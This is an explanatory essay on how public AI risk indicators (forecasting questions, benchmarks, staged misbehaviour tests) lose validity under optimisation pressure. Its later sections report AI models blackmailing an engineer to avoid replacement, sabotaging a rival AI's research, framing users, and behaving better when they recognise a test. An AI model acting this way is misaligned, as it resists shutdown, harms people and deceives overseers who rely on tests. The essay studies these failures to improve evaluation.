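# How Publicly Tracked AI Risk Indicators Lose Validity Once They Are Watched

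## What a public risk indicator is, and who has reason to move it

Nobody can observe in advance how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon, or how it would behave if it had real power and no one was watching. People who judge such risks therefore track things they can observe, such as test scores, the danger levels that developers declare for their own models, how often a model misbehaves in staged situations, and how many accidents the press reports. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that people use in this way. The underlying property is what they hope to learn about from it, such as how a model would behave when the stakes are real.

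Indicators matter because they can persuade people whom arguments don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and domain experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would shift their views. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. Even so, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, in expectation. Once money or law also depends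 on such a result, people have a reason to care what it is.

### The parts of a forecasting question

One example is Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025), a question the forecasting site opened in February 2025. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a model with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion" by the end of the year. Ten people answered, and the forecast stood at 41%.

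*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that included the same question. At that time, OpenAI graded its models from Low to Critical in four areas of risk, before counting any safeguards (hence "pre-mitigation"). If a model reached High, OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards before releasing it. High was therefore a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires added safeguards.

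The underlying property is how well a model without safeguards could change people's minds for harmful ends. The indicator is the grade OpenAI gives the model for this ability. The resolution criterion is the written rule for whether the question resolves Yes or No. This question resolves Yes if OpenAI has reported a grade of High or above by 31 December. The resolution source is the page, dataset or body used to settle the question. Here it is OpenAI, mainly through its system cards, the reports developers publish with a model to give its test results and their risk judgements. OpenAI therefore builds the model, grades it and publishes the statement that settles the question.

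In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its grading framework and stopped tracking persuasion in it. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning with its products. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the outcome of the forecasting question on persuasion as "N/A", because the answer no longer depended on how well models could change people's opinions by December. In May 2025 Binksmith and his co-authors expected to settle a companion question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. The later tally lists it as a Yes because, according to Epoch AI, the model GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

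Ambiguous resolution criteria are common in forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, calls these criteria "the small print" and gives the example of a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The rules counted him as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, which leaves it unclear whether a brief interruption would qualify, such as missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour.

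A forecasting question's detailed rules also determine how it resolves when nothing is reported. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* was about the fourth step on Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels. It would resolve No if Anthropic made no announcement before the end of 2025, whether no model had reached that level or one had and the company had not announced it. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* instead resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes results that year.

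### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The general worry about indicators is much older than AI risk tracking. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For instance, a government may notice that prices follow the money supply, try to steer the money supply, and find that prices no longer follow it.

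Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea through evaluating social programmes. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, and that ambiguity gives them more say over what the public hears. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, stated what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence does not mention this damage to the institutions being measured, such as schools or police forces. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, before Goodhart's appeared, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, places Campbell first and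 Goodhart second.

The most familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audit in British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces the sentence to a passage on examination performance. Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had put Goodhart's idea in nearly those words a year earlier. People still attribute her sentence to Goodhart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the testing and safety of language models, does so at the start.

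Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is catchier but too strong. The usable version keeps Goodhart's claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. How far it breaks down depends on the optimisation pressure, which is the effort by anyone, or by a training process, to move the indicator in a chosen direction. An indicator can be flawed without being useless. Campbell (2011), a reprint of the 1970s paper, praises psychologists for recognising degrees of validity between "total worthlessness and utter perfection", and for working with measures they knew were partly biased.

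### Four ways for the link to fail

Goodhart's law describes a result but not how it comes about. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They call anyone who uses a metric to make decisions a "regulator". The regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts whatever has a value of M above some threshold c.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise. Anything with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also had luck, so its G will on average be lower than its M suggests. The survey question on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, is subject to this effect because it was about the best score any system would reach by the end of 2025. Taking the best of many results selects for both ability and luck. Developers and researchers seldom show how large the luck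 might be. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of metric removes this effect, because every inexact metric has some noise.

In the extremal variant, a relationship holds over the familiar range and changes outside it. In the simplest model, G is M plus one constant up to some point a, and M plus a different constant beyond it. A physical example is an anemometer that reads too low in winds above its design limit. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, may be an example among AI indicators. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, and the best AI score rose from about 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later (on five of the seven problems). Among weak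 systems, a higher score may well go with more useful research. That inference is less certain far above the human median, because the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research, as Epoch AI notes, can involve millions of lines of code.

Both of these failures need only selection. Causal failure starts when the regulator intervenes. Suppose a developer sincerely wants a model that does not deceive people, and uses the rate of deception in a set of test scenarios as its guide. It then trains the model on similar scenarios. The rate falls, but perhaps only because the model has learned those scenarios, with its conduct elsewhere unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant give a classroom equivalent, in which a teacher changes the grades although the pupils have learned nothing more. In their less obvious example, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which raises the marks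 on two tests at once and weakens the correlation between them.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals who knows which metric the regulator watches. The standard example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Incident counts are vulnerable to similar gaming. A Manifold question on whether AI will cause a loss-of-control incident excludes damage below $100 million, harm from a system that operated as designed, and harm from human misuse. A company that had a loss-of-control incident would have some freedom to describe it as misuse, which would lower the count by one without changing the harm.

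Ulurmak and Kurban warn against inferring the variant from a suspicious number alone. They treat the four categories as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because each needs evidence of its own mechanism. The choice of variant also has moral implications, because only the adversarial one involves anyone working against the person who relies on the indicator.

### Who pushes which way

The direction of the pressure depends on what follows from a high or a low reading.

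| Indicator | Who has reason to move it | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial capability scores | Developers | Up | High scores attract customers and investors |
| Dangerous-capability findings that trigger duties | Developers | Down | Crossing a threshold brings safeguards, cost and delay |
| Misbehaviour rates in tests | Developers | Down | High rates damage trust and invite regulation |
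| Misbehaviour rates in tests | People who want action on AI risk | Up | Striking results get attention |
| Incident counts | Developers and firms that use their models | Down | Incidents bring liability and bad press |
| Any indicator that settles a bet | Traders | Either | It depends on which side they hold |

The upward push on commercial scores is the easiest to see. Forecasters in the 2025 survey argued that many developers tune their models to SWE-bench Verified and that some employees have the job of raising the score. Epoch AI broadly agrees, and adds that Anthropic often puts this benchmark first when it announces a model. (The final score was nonetheless 80.9%, below the median forecast of 88%.)

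Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and number of attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a reported score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified before its release, but that was the best of five attempts, and Binksmith and colleagues did not count it. It also matters whether the developer has seen the questions. A held-out test is one whose questions, and near copies of them, stayed out of training and tuning. OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for all but 50 questions. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but only the other 50 could serve as a held-out test of its models.

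The evidence on dangerous capabilities is less clear-cut than the table. Many forecasters expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, for fear of scrutiny. Their median forecast was 62%, and the actual figure was 82%. They also gave a 30% chance of a High grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that grade was given. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated the incentive to stay quiet, though it attributes more of the second error to underestimating the models. A high hacking score also advertises a capable product. A motive to hold a number down is therefore only weak evidence that a developer did so, though a few high published numbers do little to show that it never happens.

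Some people have reason to push misbehaviour rates up and others to push them down, sometimes inside the same company. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of a test in which a model resorted to blackmail was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The remark means that somebody wanted the scenario to be memorable, though it doesn't invalidate the result.

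Traders have no fixed preference about which way an indicator moves. Some try to profit through outcome manipulation, which means changing the event or reading that settles a bet rather than trading to move its price. The easiest target is often the source used to settle the bet. In March 2026, a dispute on the betting site Polymarket, with about $200,000 at stake, centered on a journalist's short post about a missile that struck open ground near Jerusalem (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The journalist's wording was easier for traders to influence than the missile's path.

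### Weak from the start, or weakened by watching

The blackmail test also shows that Goodhart's law doesn't explain every bad indicator. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it learn from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and the set-up left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs it chose blackmail. It was a mistake to read that rate as an estimate of how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary office work, even on the day it was published, before anyone had acted on it.

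Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* notes that this one detail then received widespread attention, and the company released its methods publicly. After that, a low rate on the same scenario had several possible explanations. A later model might be better behaved, it might have seen the story in its training data, or its developer might have trained it on similar cases. It might also show evaluation awareness, which means it recognizes that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this in its output. Only this later loss of meaning comes from the test being watched and falls under Goodhart's law.

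Telling the two apart requires comparing the indicator with an independent measure of the underlying property, both before and after people began to act on the indicator. If the indicator tracked the property only loosely from the start, the designers chose a poor proxy and can look for a better one. Manheim counts the search for metrics closer to the true goal as only one of two problems. It is the more tractable one, because a better proxy will also come under pressure once people start to rely on it.

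## How pressure on an indicator reduces what it tells

A small model can put numbers on what an indicator loses once people rely on it. Suppose that many developers each publish one score for a new AI model, and that the score is

I = T + e + sG

T is the underlying property, such as how reliably the model behaves when the stakes are real, and e is noise from sources such as the choice of questions or a lucky run. G is the developer's readiness to game the test, and s is the stakes, meaning how much money, law or reputation depends on the score. T, e and G are independent, and each has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A G of 0 therefore means average gaming, which may be more than none. A developer can have a high G without bad intent, for example because it employs more people to work on tests or because its training data happens to overlap more with the questions.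 For an indicator that developers want to keep low, such as a misbehaviour rate, the last term has a minus sign and the results are mirror images.

The three parts are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of I is 1 + 1 + s². T contributes 1, so it explains a share of 1/(2 + s²). With normal distributions, multiplying a score by this same fraction gives the best estimate of T.

| Stakes (s) | Share of variance from T | Share from gaming | Expected T at a score of 3 |
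|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Even with no stakes, the expected T is only half the score, because of the regressional effect Manheim and Garrabrant describe. When s is 2, a score of 3 is on average 0.5 from T, 0.5 from noise and 2 from gaming.

These estimates assume that the reader knows the stakes, s. Someone who worked out the conversion from score to T when s was 0, and still uses it when s is 2, will take a score of 3 to mean a T of 1.5 and overestimate T by a full standard deviation. This error is an example of Goodhart's original point about statistical regularities.

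### Muddled information

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this mixture of signals in general terms. It describes people who differ in two ways. Their "natural action" is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and their "gaming ability" determines how easily they can do more than that. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. In the table, gaming's share of the variance likewise rises from zero to two thirds.

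The stakes, s in the model above, correspond to the product of two components, m and β. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models the observed action as x = η + mβγ, where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easily anyone can manipulate the data, and β is how strongly the decision depends on the data. A test can therefore lose information because regulators start to rely on it more heavily, or because someone finds an easier way to raise the score, even if regulators change nothing.

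A decision-maker who notices the gaming can collect new data and estimate the relationship again. The new rule then changes behaviour, so the relationship must be estimated again, and the process may settle on a rule that fits the data it produces. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the weight on the data starts at 1 and settles at 0.7. Decisions can still be poor at that point, and Frankel and Kartik recommend giving the data even less weight.

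*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more observers see people's actions can leave the existing observers worse informed. Suppose that only a developer's own safety team reads a certain test result, so s is close to 0. Investors, regulators and bettors then begin to follow the same result, and s rises to 2. The share of the variance that reflects T falls from 0.50 to 0.17, even for the safety team, which still uses the same test in the same way.

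### When everyone games equally

All of this loss comes from differences in gaming ability between developers. If every developer had the same ability, the last term would be a constant and would not change the ranking. Suppose that s is 0 and every developer then finds a way to add exactly 1 to its score. T still explains half of the variance, and a reader who knows about the extra point can subtract it to recover the original scores.

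The chance of passing a fixed threshold does change. Ungamed scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so about 8% of them exceed a threshold of 2. If every developer adds 1 to its score, about 24% pass, and the average T among them falls from 1.3 to 0.9. If every developer instead subtracts 1, as it might on a test for dangerous capabilities, under 2% pass.

Most forecasting questions resolve on levels of this kind, including those about OpenAI's persuasion grade and the best SWE-bench Verified score, rather than on which of two developers has the better model. Gaming that raised every developer's score equally would leave the rankings unchanged. It could still change how a question about a level resolves, because that question compares this year's scores with a threshold set earlier, usually before gaming raised them.

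Forecasters who anticipate the gaming can still answer such a question well. They would say 24% instead of 8%, and over many questions they would be right about as often as they expected. But their accuracy is about I, and a good record on questions about scores does not show that forecasters or their readers know much about T. That record may partly reflect skill at predicting how hard developers will try to raise scores.

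Uneven gaming also pushes more scores past a threshold, because it spreads them out. With s at 2 and no uniform shift, about 21% of scores exceed the threshold of 2, and the average T among those is only 0.6. In practice, a uniform shift and uneven gaming are likely to occur together, since developers probably game by some positive amount on average and also differ in how much.

### Effort that moves to the measured task

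So far T has stayed the same regardless of the stakes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how T can fall. It considers an employer (the "principal") whose worker (the "agent") has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the paper's main case, the worker's costs depend on total effort across all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others.

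Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the narrow skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well. The case for rewarding the measurable task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

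A developer's safety work has a similar structure. A team might have ten weeks to improve a model, to be split between conduct that a public test covers and conduct that no test covers. Assume that each kind of conduct improves with the square root of the weeks spent on it, so the first weeks help most, and that the underlying property is the sum of the two. With five weeks on each, the tested part reaches 2.24 and the total 4.47. If the team instead spends nine weeks on the tested part, that part rises by a third to 3, but the total falls by about a tenth to 4.

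Nobody in this example cheats, and the improvement on the tested part is real. Gaming in the sense of G is closer to a case Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, in which a South Carolina geography teacher gave her students the answers to a state test in 1989. The two problems need different remedies, since catching cheats would have no effect on the team that spends nine weeks on the tested part. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another, so that strong incentives for the first do not draw effort away from the second. For a developer, that would mean having a separate group, with protected time, work on conduct that no published test covers.

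### Choosing the highest scorers

People also use indicators to select, for example when a customer buys the top-ranked model or a regulator accepts every model above a cutoff. When the distributions are normal, stricter selection always raises the average T of the models selected, even with heavy gaming, though gaming makes the gain smaller. The top 1% of scorers have an average T of 1.9 when s is 0 and 1.1 when s is 2.

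The ranking within the selected group is much less useful. When s is 0, the correlation between score and T is 0.71 across all developers and about 0.30 within the top 1%. When s is 2, it is 0.41 across all developers and about 0.14 within the top 1%. A reader can be fairly confident that the leading models are better than average and still have little idea which of them is best. On real benchmarks, the leaders' scores also often bunch together, which makes them harder to rank. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high bunching in 29.

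*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for this combination, in which the correlation goes to zero while the property keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. The paper's formula for normal distributions gives the same slope as the model here, 1/(2 + s²).

The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the true goal plus an error (e + sG in the model here) and examine what happens to the goal as selection narrows to a smaller fraction of top scorers. If the error is normally distributed, very large errors hardly ever occur, so a very high score requires a high T as well. Very large errors stay fairly common if the distribution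 follows a power law. An AI test might have such errors if most scores were off by a point or two but a leaked answer key occasionally added forty points. The top scorers would then be mostly models whose developers had the key.

In the mildest unfavourable case, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, which is thicker than a normal distribution's. Stricter selection raises the average value of the goal up to a point. Beyond that point, further selection neither raises nor lowers the average, and the correlation among top scorers is exactly zero.

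With a power-law error, the average true value of the goal first rises and then drops sharply as the cutoff rises, and the correlation among top scorers becomes negative. This happens because the larger the error needed to pass, the further the actual error tends to overshoot it, in proportion to its size. For example, if the power law has exponent 3.5, the average error above any large value x is about 1.67x. With a cutoff of 10, a model with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its expected score if it passes is 16.7. A model with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 9, and its expected score if it passes is 16. Among the models that pass, the worse one therefore tends to score higher. Extreme selection brings the average goal back to what a random choice would give, so it is harmful only compared with a more moderate cutoff.

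El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect weak if the correlation among top scorers is near zero and strong if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the terms by what happens to the goal itself, which is more useful to someone who has to choose:

| Effect | What happens to T as selection becomes stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It rises towards its maximum, and the score stays informative | T has thick tails, the error thin ones |
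| Benign | It rises towards its maximum, but the correlation goes to zero | Both are normal |
| Weak | It stops short of its maximum | T has thin tails, an independent error thick ones |
| Strong | It falls towards its minimum | The error has thick tails and is largest where T is low |

The strong effect requires a link between the error and the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, so selecting for a high measure selects for a goal close to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the goal falls without limit. The error there averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. Only the thickness of its tail varies, and it is thickest where the goal is worst, so ordinary checks for bias and spread would not reveal the problem.

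Selecting strongly on a measure can backfire even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with thick-tailed errors, selection can become counterproductive once the fraction of candidates kept is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. For a correlation of 0.99, that limit is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their rough limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one in 50 billion. These are rules of thumb, and in one of their own examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the harm begins only when one keeps about one candidate in four million.

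They also simulated 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user. They scored each version with a measure that underestimated how far past recommendations would shift the user's tastes, but its correlation with the user's true satisfaction was still 0.8. The version that scored highest on this measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best version had 56,539. They regard this result as only suggestive, because they chose the set-up.

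Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that the strong effect is plausibly the default when developers optimise general-purpose AI hard, that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers therefore need a limit on optimisation. The theorems support the second claim better than the first. The turning point depends on the tail of an error that nobody observes directly, but the theorems don't establish what tails the errors of real AI indicators have. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring these tails as future work.

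### Real improvement, and gaming that carries information

The numerical model leaves out the possibility that being measured leads developers to improve their models. Suppose again that every score rises by 1 and 24% of developers pass the threshold of 2. The scores are the same whether the extra point comes from pure gaming or from real improvement, but the average T among those that pass is 0.9 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Frankel and Kartik also leave this possibility out, since they treat all manipulation as effort that produces nothing of value.

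The assumption that T and G are independent also matters, because the same amount of pressure can make an indicator more informative or nearly worthless, depending on which developers respond to it. If the correlation between T and G is 0.6, developers with better models are also more willing to push their scores up. When s is 2, T then explains 58% of the variance in scores, compared with 50% when nobody games them. If the correlation is −0.6, T explains about 1% at the same s, and a higher score implies a slightly lower T.

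The favourable case has occurred in education. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies Brazil's national school exam, the ENEM, which began as a measure of school quality with little at stake for individual students. Federal universities adopted it for admissions from 2009, some at once and others years later. The study could therefore compare similar students who took the same exam with low or high stakes, and follow them through college records.

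As a critic of high-stakes testing would predict, gaps in average scores between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%, with especially large gains at private schools whose curriculum focused on exam preparation. But the correlation between scores and whether students stayed in college and graduated also rose, by roughly 10 to 30%. It rose even among students in the same college programmes, so the increase was not only due to students with better scores getting into programmes where more people graduate. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills, especially those that best predicted success in college. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were too early in their careers.

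Reyes and colleagues suggest that the ability to prepare for an exam partly reflects work ethic and a capacity to learn, which also help at college. A developer that prepares for a coding test by training a model on a broad range of programming problems may likewise get a model that programs better, but training on near copies of the test questions probably won't have that effect. In the Brazilian study, researchers could distinguish useful preparation from preparation that only raised scores because they had years of graduation records to compare with the scores. People who read an AI safety score seldom have a comparable record of how the model later behaved.

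## Training models on the behaviour that is tested

A model's rate of misbehaviour in a staged test, such as the blackmail scenario, might fall for three reasons other than better conduct.

The developer may have trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the test. A test that exposes a fault also shows what the fault looks like, so training on similar examples is the obvious way to fix it.

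A published test can also enter the training data without anyone choosing to put it there. Developers train models on text from across the internet, which soon includes the test, papers about it and news reports on how earlier models did on it.

Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better in a test than it would elsewhere. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test scenarios, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. The measured rate is then 2%, although the model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Researchers could discard every run in which the model mentions being tested. The remaining runs would show the correct 10% if the model mentions every test it recognises, but only about 3% if it mentions half of them.

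### The honeypot tests

The blackmail scenario that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4 belongs to a suite of tests for what the company calls agentic misalignment. An agent here is a model that uses tools such as email to carry out a task with little supervision. Each test is a honeypot, a situation that gives the model a goal and an opportunity to advance it by doing something harmful. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes two additions to the suite, one in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research and another in which it can frame a user for serious crimes. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and models from several other companies repeatedly took such opportunities.

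*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this. It attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In honeypot tests, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as a fictional AI might. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

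### Refusals, reasons and advice

The main experiments started from Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of honeypot. Anthropic had finished pretraining the model, the first stage of training, which uses general text, before it published the blackmail test. Descriptions of the test in the pretraining data therefore cannot explain any change in that rate.

The team first trained the model on near copies of the test. It had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, collected responses to them, and used another model to remove the responses in which the assistant did what the scenario tempted it to do. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect.

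For the next version, the team generated the responses with added instructions saying, for example, that the model was deeply opposed to deception and left final decisions to humans. It removed these instructions before training. Both versions of the assistant refused the bait, but the new one more often discussed its values and explained why taking the bait would be wrong.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the honeypot tests |
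|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with refusals and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. The amount of data does not explain the gap between 15% and 3%. When the researchers repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, the results were similar.

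The advice data was quite unlike the test. In these conversations a user has the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and nothing to gain. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to relax a rule that requires human approval before automatic defences can affect much of the network. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier accident, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Such data matched the best result from near copies with about one twenty-eighth of the text. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting rate as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.)

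An unfamiliar topic was not enough by itself. Claude had also rewritten every response, as a last step, to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. When the team skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

The researchers then gave several of these models a held-out test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which another model plays the user, invents the setting and looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on near copies of the honeypots had cut the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots to a twentieth, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

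This matches the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Before the extra training, a model with a low honeypot rate was probably better behaved in other ways too. Afterwards the low rate was no longer good evidence of that.

The advice data deserves some of the same suspicion, because the team tried many versions of its training data and judged them largely by the honeypot rate. It may therefore have selected partly for whatever happens to lower that rate. The wider assessment is a better guide, though it also comes from Anthropic and covers a finite list of failures.

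### Three released models

Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near copies of the honeypot tests. In about 52,000 prompts from the suite, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice. Anthropic's system card does not mention the training alongside this result, though elsewhere it describes one set of honeypots as very similar to scenarios used in training. A reader who saw only the headline result would have given it too much weight. Kutasov and colleagues later wrote that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves in situations far from its training data, and far more often than Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models.

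Sonnet 4.5's outputs also contained remarks about being tested much more often than those of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found such remarks in 16.6% of its runs with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 in its tests, while other models had rates of up to 12%. It could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

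When the institute asked models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors, so it had not necessarily become better at spotting tests. Anthropic thinks the model could probably already recognise tests near the start of the later stages of training, and that further training made this recognition more prominent.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic tried to suppress the recognition itself. A model processing text produces numbers called activations, and some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. To find a pattern for fiction, for instance, researchers ran the model on a sentence describing a scenario as fictional and another describing it as real, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. While the model took a test, they shifted its activations away from this pattern, which should make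 the situation seem more real to it. They repeated this with 14 patterns related to fiction, fakery and testing.

| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour normally | Highest misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to its training data (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | a few per cent |
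| Framing a user for financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the first set, most patterns gave misbehaviour rates between 0 and 5%. Pushing the model along ten random patterns produced no misbehaviour, so the increase probably did not come from disturbing the model in general.

Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed, misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots. At face value, evaluation awareness could account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the set closest to its training data, but much less of its improvement on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. These comparisons are rough. The suppressed patterns may have included some ethical caution as well as awareness, which would exaggerate the effect of awareness. Suppression may also have been incomplete, which would understate it.

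Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 differently. According to the model's system card, its training included no honeypot-like scenarios, and Anthropic also removed other material it suspected of encouraging remarks about tests. The training used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma, much like the advice data. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment suite. Suppressing its awareness of being tested did not change its results on research sabotage and framing, and raised its blackmail rate slightly. Misbehaviour rose modestly in the wider automated assessment, but random patterns produced some of the same increase. Anthropic cautions that the experiments on the two models used different patterns and tests, but judges that awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less.

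Opus 4.5 nevertheless mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. An early version mentioned them less often, but the rate rose during training. Anthropic suspects this happened because it had taught the model to think about the motives behind a request, and testing is one plausible motive. Haiku 4.5 mentioned tests more often than either model. Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on the suite because it did not trust them, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

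The models thus scored almost the same on the suite but behaved differently elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in much more than its honeypot training. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, an outside commentary, argues that developers who test with synthetic honeypots should not also train on them, but notes that Anthropic may have removed more than the honeypots. It also guesses that suppression had so little effect on Opus 4.5 because the model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

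### Evaluation awareness in other models

The effect probably extends beyond Claude. Anthropic notes in the system card for Sonnet 4.5 that other researchers have also found that models rarely misbehave when they mention being tested, and the company expects evaluation awareness to influence other developers' models too.

A developer could respond by training a model not to mention tests. Anthropic did not do this with Opus 4.5; it only removed material from the model's training. Researchers have found that penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to conceal it.

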